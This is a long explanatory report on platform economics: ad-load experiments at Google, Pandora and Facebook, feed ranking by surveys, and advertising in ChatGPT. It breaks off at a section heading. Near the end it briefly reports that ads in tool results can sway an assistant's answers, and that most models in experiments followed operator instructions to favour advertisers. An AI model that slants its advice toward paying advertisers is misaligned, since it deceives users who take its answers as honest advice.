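Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether bad advertisements teach people to stop clicking on advertisements in general. Simply showing one group more advertisements and comparing click rates couldn't answer this, because that group would click differently anyway on different pages. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolated the effect of learning. Google showed one group the usual advertisements and another group a changed set, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same thing. Any difference in click rates that remained came from what people had learned during those months.

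This method gave no results until the test was over, so the team added another comparison. Each day it showed the changed set of advertisements to a new random group of people who normally saw the usual ones, and compared that group with people who had been seeing the changed set all along. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day and differed only in their past experience, so the team could track the learning during the test.

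People shown relevant ads that led to good websites became more willing to click on later ads, while people shown poor ads became less willing. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude that this willingness depends most on user satisfaction. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

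A company that halves its number of advertisements can lose less than half its advertising income, because it can remove the worst ones first. If the removed half had brought in 20% of the income, the rest would need to earn 25% more to make up for it. They could do so if people learned that Google's advertisements were worth looking at and clicked on them more often.

This is the best evidence that a company can earn more by showing fewer advertisements, but Google published no revenue figures with it. The tests measured how willing people were to click, so they don't show whether anyone searched more because the pages were better. People inside Google also continued to disagree about how many advertisements to show, and in 2019 Fox was complaining about two and a half screens of them on some mobile searches.

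### Pandora's listeners

Hohnhold and colleagues say it is misguided to think that more advertisements mean more money over the long run. Pandora, an American music service that plays advertisements between songs, tested something close to this between June 2014 and April 2016. It randomly assigned listeners to nine groups of about 1.8 million each, plus a larger comparison group. Each of the nine groups heard three, four or six breaks an hour, and each break had one advertisement, two, or alternated between one and two.

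The number of advertisements varied less between groups than Pandora had planned, because it could not always find an advertiser to fill a break and ran the test only in its mobile apps. The groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour on average. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that by the last month each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The group with the most advertisements listened 2.9% less than the comparison group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

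The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, so a test lasting a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. Most of the lost listening came from people who opened Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it altogether. On days when people listened, they did so for nearly as long as before, perhaps because they listened for the length of a commute or a shift.

More advertisements also led some people to pay $4.99 a month for Pandora's ad-free version. For each extra advertisement per hour, the share of listeners with a subscription rose by about 0.14 percentage points, while the share who had stopped listening rose by 0.34 points. Pandora lost more than two listeners for each subscriber it gained. People aged 55 and over were about twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, and younger listeners were more likely to leave.

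The gain in subscriptions also arrives before the full loss in listening. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on subscriptions settled within six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. A manager who judged the change after six months would have counted all the new subscribers but only some of the lost listening.

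### The ad load that earns most

Goli and colleagues found that listening fell in a straight line as advertisements increased. With the comparison group's listening set at 100, the line is:

listening = 107.6 − 2.08 × ads per hour

If advertisers pay the same price for every advertisement, income is proportional to listening multiplied by ads per hour:

| Ads per hour | Listening | Advertising income (3 ads = 100) |
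|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101 | 100 |
| 5 | 97 | 160 |
| 10 | 87 | 285 |
| 26 | 54 | 458 |
| 35 | 35 | 401 |

Pandora's income would be highest at about 26 advertisements an hour, even though it would lose nearly half its listening. Up to that point, each additional advertisement brings in more from the people who stay than it loses from those who leave. Using the loss measured in a short test, which is a third as large, the same calculation gives a maximum at about 74 advertisements an hour.

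The figure of 26 is not realistic, because Pandora tested nothing above five and many people would surely switch to another service long before a quarter of each hour was advertising. The price would also fall, because Pandora would have to find buyers for many more advertisements. If each extra advertisement above the usual 3.6 an hour lowered the price by 10% of its original level, the best load would be about 6.3 an hour. With the loss measured in the short test, it would be about 6.6, so in this case the falling price limits the load much more than the loss of listeners does.

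The comparison between three and five advertisements is more reliable because it stays close to what Pandora tested. Going from three to five reduces listening by 4% and raises income by 60% if the price per advertisement stays the same. The long-run loss of listeners was much larger than a short test would have shown, but still far too small for fewer advertisements to bring in more money. Goli and colleagues could not settle the question with Pandora's actual revenue because their agreement with the company barred them from publishing a full cost-benefit analysis.

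Google and Pandora may have reached different results because advertisers paid them for different things. Google usually earns money from search ads when people click on them, so it loses income as soon as people learn to ignore them. Pandora sold its ads in advance. Listeners who stopped paying attention during the breaks still heard the ads, so Pandora lost money only if listeners left or advertisers noticed that their ads no longer worked.

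### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013 Facebook has shown no advertisements in the feeds of a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. In 2022 researchers asked people in this group and people with ordinary feeds whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for an amount between $5 and $100, and told them that some would receive a real offer. More than 53,000 users in 13 countries answered. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the typical user wanted $31.95 to leave for the month if she saw no advertisements and $31.04 if she did. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance.

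People who saw advertisements on Facebook spent 9.4% less time there than people who didn't, but both groups asked for almost the same amount of money to give it up. The advertisements may have helped some people find things they wanted to buy, or the posts that replaced them may not have been worth much.

Christiano's bargain depends more on the size of the difference than on whether it is exactly zero. The results are consistent with the typical user valuing a feed without advertisements at up to about $3 a month more than a feed with them. At the time, Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month from each user worldwide, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. Removing the advertisements was probably worth less to most people than it would have cost Facebook. Some people may dislike advertisements far more than the typical user, and we can learn little about them from a study of the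 median.

The experiment removed advertisements for one group but ranked both groups' feeds by Facebook's usual formula, so the result can't show what the nurse would pay for a feed that follows her reflective preferences. The people who saw no advertisements were also still using a service that advertisers paid for. If Facebook removed advertisements for everyone, it would have less money to spend on the product, and small sellers would find it harder to reach customers.

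The same group of users came up when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta for buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. In *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025), the FTC argued that Meta had tripled the number of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the United States without materially reducing use. According to Meta's own figure, people without advertisements spent 7.1% more time on Facebook, while data from an expert witness showed 9% more.

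The FTC thought people put up with more advertisements because they had no alternative to Meta's apps. Judge James Boasberg disagreed and dismissed the FTC's antitrust case against Meta in November 2025. He thought people were getting more in return because the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had improved. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta* (2025), the evidence also suggested that removing 80% of advertisements would increase Facebook use by only 3% among teenagers and young adults, the groups most sensitive to them. On either explanation, Meta risked little by adding more advertisements, and these figures alone would give a company no financial reason to show fewer.

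### Changes that brought people back

Some changes to other parts of these services did better. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described a test in which the company sent people only a few of their most relevant notifications. At first these people visited less often, so a two-week test would have led Facebook to keep sending the rest. But over about a year, the loss in visits turned into a gain, and people were more satisfied with their notifications.

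People can learn to ignore notifications, as they do advertisements, or switch them off. Suppose the nurse gets ten a day and opens two. If she gets annoyed and turns them all off, Facebook loses the visits they prompted for good. If it sends her only the three she is most likely to care about, it may lose a visit this week but can still reach her next year.

A headline that hides the main fact gets clicks but disappoints the people who click. Facebook demotes such headlines, along with copied posts and links to pages full of advertisements, and in most of its experiments this increased the share of people who kept using the service. In 2012, YouTube began recommending videos by how long people would watch them. It accepted a short-term fall in clicks and found that more people kept coming back.

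Meta has also given up revenue in the short term to compete. When TikTok threatened to take its users, Meta introduced short videos called Reels, showed fewer advertisements in them than in the main feed, and expected to earn less at first. Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a group from whom Meta withheld them, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. But Meta's reward was this increase in viewing time, which a feed that stops after ten minutes of family clips could not offer.

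### Changes that cost Facebook time and visits

In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, which was about 5% of the total, or roughly two minutes per daily user. It did this partly by showing fewer viral videos. The number of daily users in the United States and Canada also fell slightly in the last quarter of 2017, for the first time. Yet Facebook's advertising revenue was 48% higher than a year earlier, mostly because it charged much more for each advertisement.

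The revenue figure shows that Facebook could afford the change, but not that the change paid for itself, because prices might have risen just as much without it. Facebook also announced in January 2018 that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments and to exchanges between friends. Zuckerberg presented this as giving up some of the time people spent on Facebook for the sake of their wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal later published internal memos in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and reported that the company had also been worried about a decline in commenting and posting. The new ranking is therefore a doubtful example of putting users first, even if Facebook meant it as one.

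A 2020 test at Facebook shows the conflict more clearly. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. This is close to the second and third steps of Christiano's procedure, although the question was about society rather than what the user wants to see. When Facebook strongly demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad, users saw fewer of them but opened the app less often. The New York Times reported that Facebook then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent. Facebook approved the weaker version.

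The company could have accepted fewer visits in exchange for a better feed. It could also have run the strong version for a year to see whether people came back, as they did with notifications. The reported results don't show that people would have returned, but a short test can't rule it out.

Chronological feeds have reduced the time users spend on social media more in longer tests. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on the app, and their use was still falling. In 2020 Meta gave some users a fully chronological feed for three months. Averaged over the whole period, they spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The earlier test kept some of Facebook's ranking rules, so the difference in length may explain only part of the gap.

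A chronological feed is also a poor substitute for a feed based on users' preferences. It favours whoever posts most often, and as Moehring and colleagues note, it rewards spam-like behaviour. In the 2020 test, it increased the share of political news on Facebook by about 40%, which many users may not have wanted. The drop in time spent is therefore weak evidence about how much people would use a feed ranked by something other than engagement.

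One small test suggests that some changes would cost almost no advertising revenue. Facebook's users regularly say in surveys that they want more posts from friends. When the company increased such posts by 20% in some people's feeds, time spent hardly changed. Boasberg took this as a sign that people don't really want more of them. But users could prefer their friends' posts and still spend the same amount of time on the app. If so, Facebook could have given users what they asked for and lost little revenue, though it would also have gained little.

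### Tests by outside researchers

Researchers outside the companies have tested other kinds of ranking by changing what people see in their browsers. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid the most toxic posts from volunteers and estimated that removing the worst 7% on Facebook reduced how much content people viewed by 20%. The drop is surprisingly large for the amount hidden, and some of it may reflect differences in who dropped out of the study. If even half of it is real, making the feed more civil would cost a company a lot of advertising revenue.

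In *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with about 1,250 users of X before the 2024 American election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers moved these posts down the feed. The participants came to feel slightly warmer towards the other party. The experiment shows that outsiders can now rank a live feed by something other than engagement. It lasted only ten days, too short to tell whether people would eventually use such a feed more or less.

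### Which changes paid

The changes that paid off mostly removed things that users could learn to ignore or switch off, such as poor search advertisements, unwanted notifications and misleading headlines. In each case, these had made people less willing to respond, and the company earned more after cutting them. Strongly demoting posts that people called bad for the world and replacing ranking with chronological order both removed things that kept people coming back, and use stayed lower for as long as Facebook measured it. Halving the advertisements on a music service or a social feed would probably lose money too, because few people leave because of them.

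Waiting longer therefore helps users only if they eventually respond in a way that costs the company money. If the nurse opens the app every evening no matter what it shows her, a ten-year experiment would favour the posts that hold her attention longest, just as a two-week one does. None of these experiments compared Christiano's feed with an ordinary one for a year, so they don't show how many people would come back for it.

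The companies also supplied most of this evidence and had an interest in it. Google staff wrote the account of its advertising tests. Four of the seven people who wrote the Facebook study work at Meta, and a fifth worked there during the research. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and outsiders could not have run experiments on this scale, but a company can choose which results to publish. Facebook itself told the public about its notification test, while the public learned about the downside of demoting bad posts from a newspaper.

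Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. Twelve months is a much better minimum than two weeks, though it would have been slightly too short for Pandora, whose listeners took up to 15 months to react fully.

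## What social feeds have done with surveys and user controls

In his forecast, Christiano gave Google and Facebook until the end of 2021 to run a service that surveyed users in detail and explicitly optimised for the preferences they expressed. Facebook had already started to move in this direction. By late 2013 its managers could see that people were liking more posts than ever, but not whether they were more satisfied with Facebook. Slate's *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* (2016), the article that Dai and Christiano discussed, reports that the managers set a new goal of showing people all the posts that really mattered to them and none that didn't. They knew this might reduce engagement in the short term, and perhaps revenue.

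### Facebook's feed quality panel

Facebook set up a "feed quality panel" in the summer of 2014 to find out which posts mattered. It paid several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and review their own feeds. They wrote a short paragraph about each post, and Facebook asked them how much they liked the post and what they would rather have seen. Facebook later replaced them with a representative sample of Americans who did the reviews from home, and in 2015 it began adding people in other countries.

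Engineers used the panel largely to learn which kinds of behaviour were reliable signs of what people liked. One product manager suspected that people like the posts they look at longest, but knew they might also stare at something shocking that they would rather not have seen. The panel's ratings supported using viewing time, as long as Facebook compared the time someone spent on a post with the time they spent on others and allowed for slow internet connections. In June 2015 Facebook announced that it would rank posts higher if users spent longer looking at them, so the panel's detailed opinions affected everyone else's feed by adding another measure of engagement.

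Facebook also showed ordinary users the top-ranked post in their feed next to a lower-ranked one and asked which they would rather read. Facebook would say only that their choices "sometimes" matched the ranking.

Before launch, every change went through a simulation, a trial on employees and a trial on a small share of users. At a weekly meeting, the ranking team then questioned the engineer about the results, including the effect on advertising revenue. The team could therefore have rejected a popular change because it lost too much revenue, though Slate reports no such case. Mosseri said he was not particularly worried about a conflict, because giving surveys more weight and users more control had so far increased both engagement and time spent. This supports Christiano's view that serving users would cost little, but a company that tests every change this way will mostly launch changes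 that don't lose it much revenue.

### How Facebook used the answers

Facebook also learned from surveys that high engagement did not always mean people wanted to see a post. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) explains that hoaxes drew many comments and reshares, which the company would normally take as a sign of interest, but people said they did not want to see them.

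The "meaningful social interactions" ranking of 2018 nevertheless relied heavily on comments and reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system Facebook used to measure the ranking's success. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how well the people involved knew each other. Before multipliers, a holiday photograph with 300 likes and two significant comments would earn 360 points, while a quarrel with 50 likes and 15 significant comments would earn 500.

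That summer Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Facebook kept the new ranking after tests in August showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

In 2019 Facebook began to use survey answers more directly. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how the company asked people which friends they were closest to, how interested they were in a Page they followed, how important a group was to them and whether a post was worth their time. Facebook then looked for patterns in the answers. Close friends, for example, often appear in the same photographs or check in at the same places. A model could use these patterns to predict the close friends of users who had never taken the survey and move those friends' posts up the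 feed. To predict whether a link was worth someone's time, Facebook combined such patterns with facts about the post, including how much engagement it had received.

Facebook relies mostly on the model because so few people answer the surveys. Social Media Today reported that users filled out "tens of thousands" of them a day. At 50,000 a day, Facebook would need more than 160 years to get one answer from each of its three billion users.

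Gupta (2021), a product director at Facebook, announced further survey questions in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, such as whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted to see more or less about cooking, sport or politics. Gupta wrote that engagement would remain "one of many types of signals" in the ranking. Facebook did not say how much weight it gave a predicted survey answer relative to a predicted comment.

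In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on feed quality, asked Zuckerberg to remove a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for posts about health and civic matters, where early tests showed that this reduced false content. Stepanov wrote in a memo afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions. This shows that a change with other benefits still had to protect engagement, although the proposal dealt with false and divisive posts and so did not directly test whether Facebook would give users what they asked for in surveys.

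In August 2021, Facebook moved some way towards the proposal by expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts (Owen, 2021). Hagey and Horwitz describe this as part of a broader effort to show less politics, which followed user surveys and criticism of Facebook's role before the riot at the US Capitol. Public pressure seems to have moved the company as Christiano expected, though only on political posts.

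### YouTube's valued watchtime

YouTube has gone further in defining what it wants to measure. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, it says it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". If the nurse watches 40 minutes of quarrels that she rates two stars and ten minutes of her sister's clips that she rates five, her watchtime is 50 minutes but her valued watchtime is ten.

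YouTube trains a model on the ratings to predict how each viewer would rate videos they haven't been asked about. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. This is very close to the middle steps of Christiano's procedure. YouTube then uses the predictions alongside clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and adjusts the importance of each for different people. It doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how often a predicted rating outweighs predicted watch time.

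Valued watchtime also still counts minutes, so a system that maximised it would rank a four-star 40-minute film above a five-star ten-minute clip, even on a night when the nurse wanted to sleep. YouTube sometimes puts the good of society, which Christiano thought a feed's goal could include, ahead of users' satisfaction. For example, it does not want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even to people who say they are very satisfied with them.

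### A survey score in Facebook Reels

Meta has published the most detail about a survey model for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes it in roughly these steps:

1. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks, on a scale of one to five, how well the video just shown matches the user's interests.
2. It corrects for the fact that some groups answer more often than others and reduces each answer to a yes or a no.
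3. It trains a small model to predict the answer. The inputs include the main ranking model's own predictions, such as how likely the user is to watch or like the video.
4. It adds the result to the formula that produces the final order. Videos with a high predicted interest get "a modest boost" and those with a low one move down.

When Meta's earlier rules picked a video as a good match for a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks are still wrong. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept using the service.

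These results are good for users, but they are little evidence of what Meta would sacrifice for them, because the change also increased engagement. The survey question is also narrow. The nurse could truthfully answer that a video of strangers quarrelling matches her interests very well. Facebook's 2019 question about whether a post was worth the user's time came closer to measuring reflective preferences.

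The survey score is one of many inputs to the formula. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind the ranking. Eight concern watching, clicking or liking, such as how likely the user is to move on to another reel after finishing one. The other two are how likely the user is to hide a reel or ask to see less like it. None is a predicted survey answer. The list is incomplete, so this doesn't mean that Meta has dropped the score, but it fits the description of the boost as modest.

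*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) has a goal much closer to Christiano's. It aims to rank videos to maximise the user's "true satisfaction". It treats questionnaire answers as the direct sign of satisfaction and uses the much larger record of clicks and viewing to help predict that satisfaction. As in Christiano's proposal, viewing time would count only as evidence of satisfaction.

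### Telling the feed what to show

Users can also say what they want without waiting for a survey. By 2016 Facebook let people unfollow a friend, see less of a certain kind of post or choose accounts to see first. But the options were behind a small grey arrow, and Slate reported that most people never found them. Language models let users type a request instead, and several platforms have added this feature since 2025.

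YouTube's version, the custom feed, became available to users in the United States on 27 May 2026, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). The user types a prompt, such as a request for guided meditations of under ten minutes for unwinding after work, and YouTube fills a separate tab with matching videos. Mynavi News' *YouTube、「カスタムフィード」を追加 おすすめフィードを自分で作れるように* (2026) says that Google's Gemini model reportedly generates the feed. At first each person could keep only one feed. By October the limit was three, or eight for YouTube Premium subscribers, according to Rijo's *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (2026).

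The ordinary Home feed is still the default, and a custom feed's prompt expires if the user leaves it idle for 30 days. Social Media Today described an earlier experiment in which people could use a prompt to change the Home feed itself. In the released version, YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed may influence Home recommendations. The nurse's prompt therefore affects her Home feed only through the videos she goes on to watch, which is the kind of evidence YouTube already had.

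A custom feed may not cost YouTube much. Videos in it earn money the same way as videos on Home, so income falls only if people watch less or watch videos that advertisers value less. YouTube says it is closely monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue, as Facebook did with every change to its feed in 2016.

Other platforms differ mainly in how long a request lasts. In December 2025, Instagram launched Your Algorithm, which shows people the topics it uses to choose their Reels and lets them ask for more or less of each. On Threads, also owned by Meta, a user can request a change to her feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and the change lasts three days. A user who wanted to see fewer quarrels permanently would have to ask more than a hundred times a year. Since 2023, Bluesky has let people build feeds with their own ranking rules, and anyone can add one of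 these feeds to her home screen and keep it there.

X uses Grok, a language model made by its sister company xAI, to rank posts in its feed, a change that Android Authority dates to September 2025. But a language model can be used to rank posts for any goal, and the weights that X published in August 2026 still raise a post's score for predicted replies and likes.

These controls improve on the grey arrow because a person can describe a reflective preference in her own words. But most of them change the ordinary ranking only for people who ask. The experiment by Braghieri and colleagues suggests that many more people would probably use such controls if companies showed them to everyone.

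### The verdict on the forecast

Taken literally, Christiano's forecast came true. Well before the end of 2021, Facebook was asking people what they wanted to see, training models on their answers and using the predictions to rank posts. YouTube did much the same. Facebook's questions about friends, Pages, groups, topics and single posts together make a fairly detailed survey, though the word "detailed" is debatable. The larger surveys asked only a question or two at a time, and the panel that gave more detail, writing a paragraph on every post, predated the forecast and had only about 1,000 members.

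Both companies "explicitly optimised" for preferences if that only requires a predicted survey answer to raise a post's score. There is no sign that either did so in the stricter sense, where preferences are the goal and engagement is only evidence of them. The looser sense fits the forecast's wording better, because the forecast left room for other goals. Christiano can also point out that the surveys often increased engagement, and that companies have moved gradually in his direction over the decade he gave them, which ends in December 2026.

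Dai, however, had expected Facebook to do something very similar and to stop where it began to cost much profit. He said Christiano's proposal went beyond Facebook's 2016 practice in three ways: it would predict each person's preferences rather than rely on averages, aim at what people want on reflection, and leave engagement and revenue out of the goal. Facebook and YouTube now predict individual users' survey answers, but they have made only limited progress on identifying what users want on reflection, and their ranking formulas still include engagement.

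Dai's view explains the record better than Christiano's. Both men would have expected companies to adopt surveys that raise engagement, so the Reels results don't favour either. They disagreed about improvements with a substantial cost. On those, Zuckerberg's condition in 2020 and Facebook's choice of the weaker demotion for posts that users called "bad for the world" support Dai. The strongest evidence for Christiano is the 2021 change to political posts, which Facebook made after years of complaints and without publishing what it cost.

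## How AI assistants are funded and where they show advertising

Facebook and YouTube already earned their money from advertisers when they began asking users what they wanted to see. OpenAI built a large business on subscriptions and sales to other companies before it showed ads in ChatGPT, so it had more freedom than they had to decide how to pay for the free version. In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for the company and said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling".

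### OpenAI's first year of advertising

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February, with logged-in adults who used the free version or the cheap Go subscription. OpenAI does not show ads to people on more expensive plans, or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18.

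The first ads in ChatGPT cost $60 per thousand views. AdExchanger reported that Target, Ford and Adobe bought some, but that most of the clients OpenAI approached at one search-marketing firm declined, citing the cost and the lack of data on how chatbot ads perform. OpenAI has since lowered its prices, and in May it opened a trial self-service system and let advertisers pay by the click, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). By October the platform covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, 2026).

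OpenAI reports its advertising income as an annual rate, which scales up a short period's income to a full year:

| Date in 2026 | Annual rate of advertising income |
|---|---|
| About two months after launch | $100 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion |
| Early November | $2 billion |
| 30 November | $3 billion |

The first figure comes from The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* and the second from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The last figure covers only Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she did not want to oversell it and that $3 billion would take a while to become a steady rate.

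The journalist Gupta reports in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI's total income was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November. Advertising brings in $2 billion a year, about 4% of that total, so OpenAI depends far less on advertisers than Meta or Google does. But its total income had hardly changed in two months, while its advertising income was growing quickly.

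### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

OpenAI described its system in an engineering post in October. Drawing on the accounts in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* and AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the steps are roughly these:

1. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries that describe what the user might want to buy. If she allows personalised ads, it also uses nonsensitive information from her past chats.
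2. The system searches for ads that match. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe situations where their ad would fit, but they can't insist on particular conversations.
3. The system filters and scores the candidates. OpenAI trains the orchestrator to consider whether an ad would be useful to the user before it considers what the ad is worth to the advertiser.
4. The best candidates enter an auction, which picks a winner and sets the price. If nothing suitable turns up, ChatGPT shows no ad, which OpenAI counts as a success.

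For example, if someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might search for hiking shoes, even though the user never connected the two subjects.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe the auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the standard version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to keep first place. Suppose the nurse asks about work shoes. One maker bids $2 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.9, for a score of 1.8. Another bids $3 and its ad has a relevance of 0.5, for a score of 1.5. The first maker wins and pays about $1.67 a click, the bid that would bring its score down to 1.5.

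The nurse gets the more relevant ad even though its maker bid less. But if the second maker raised its bid to $4, it would win with a score of 2.0. How much relevance protects her depends on how OpenAI estimates it and the minimum score OpenAI accepts. Similarly, a feed's treatment of satisfaction depends on the weight the company gives it. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the topic of the prompt. SE Ranking is a marketing firm, and some of these ads may have been useful anyway, but the figure suggests that OpenAI's standard was not very strict at the time.

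Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and don't see anyone's chats. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they saw it, delete their advertising data or turn off personalisation. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI has started without personalised ads.

### Beside the answer or inside it

OpenAI puts ads in a labelled box, usually below the answer, and runs its ad system separately from the model that writes the answer. According to OpenAI, advertisers can't buy a mention in the answer itself. Users can ignore the box, or at least treat it as a sales pitch, but if payment changed the answer, they would read the sales pitch as advice.

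Qiu and Mei give a definition that makes the distinction measurable:

commercial influence = chance that the assistant recommends a product with the payment − chance that it does so without

Suppose an assistant would recommend the $110 shoes in 20 of every 100 conversations like the nurse's if nobody paid. If it recommends them in 35 when the maker pays, the payment's influence on its answers is 15 percentage points. If the payment buys only an ad box and the answers stay the same, that influence is zero, even if the box persuades some people to buy the shoes.

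Payment could affect more than which product an assistant names. Qiu and Mei distinguish influence over products from influence over how an answer frames a subject, what the user does next and what she comes to prefer. An assistant might never mention the $110 pair of shoes but stress cushioning, which that pair has, and say little about grip, which it lacks. It might send her to one shop's checkout, or persuade her over several months that expensive shoes are a medical necessity. These forms of influence are harder to detect because there is no product name to look for.

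SE Ranking found that in 96% of cases, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source in its answer. Search Engine Land reports from the same study that the answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.4% of the time. It is therefore very unlikely that ChatGPT is set up to mention every advertiser. The study can't rule out a smaller effect of advertising on the answers, because it doesn't show how often ChatGPT would have mentioned those brands if they had not advertised.

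Ads beside the answer can also give the operator a reason to change the answer, even if no advertiser asks for it. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, an ad earns 6 cents each time it is shown. If a quarter of answers carry an ad, the operator earns an average of 1.5 cents when the assistant settles the nurse's question at once and 6 cents when it takes four exchanges. The safeguard against this is OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent, which Asad Awan, who leads the advertising product, repeated to AdExchanger. The separate promise that advertisers don't influence answers doesn't cover it.

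Companies other than the assistant's operator can also put ads inside an answer. Assistants increasingly get information from outside tools, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that supply ads along with that information. If an assistant reads an ad in a tool's results, the ad may affect what it writes even though the operator sold no advertising. Operators can also use an assistant's standing instructions to make it favor advertisers' products, and in experiments most models have followed such instructions.

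### Who sees the ads

The first detailed independent study of these ads is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups. They ran 335 prompts through these accounts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

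Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an ad fell by about 2%. Between two accounts $50,000 apart, this compounds to a fall of nearly two thirds, though because 2% is a rounded figure, the true fall could be anywhere from about 53% to 72%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference by race but thought their sample was too small to settle the matter.

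The result is surprising because, as Wiblin pointed out, richer people are usually worth more to advertisers. The audit counted ads but did not measure what advertisers paid for them, so richer accounts might have received fewer but more expensive ads. The simulated accounts may also have had different kinds of conversation, or advertisers may have targeted different customers. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and they did not conclude that OpenAI deliberately targets the poor. The gap is probably wider among real users, since those who can afford the Plus plan can avoid ads by subscribing.

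The ads were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product. Retailers and information businesses supplied about 57% of the ads. The audit did not test whether advertising changed the answers, and it covered only the early months of the programme, before OpenAI introduced some newer ad formats.

Its totals imply fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Marketing firms report much higher figures. SE Ranking found an ad on 26% of commercial prompts, and Evertune published *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. These firms sell services to advertisers and tend to test questions that advertisers care about, so the counts don't really conflict. Someone asking ChatGPT which shoes to buy is much more likely to see an ad than someone asking it to explain photosynthesis.

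### Google, Microsoft, Meta and others

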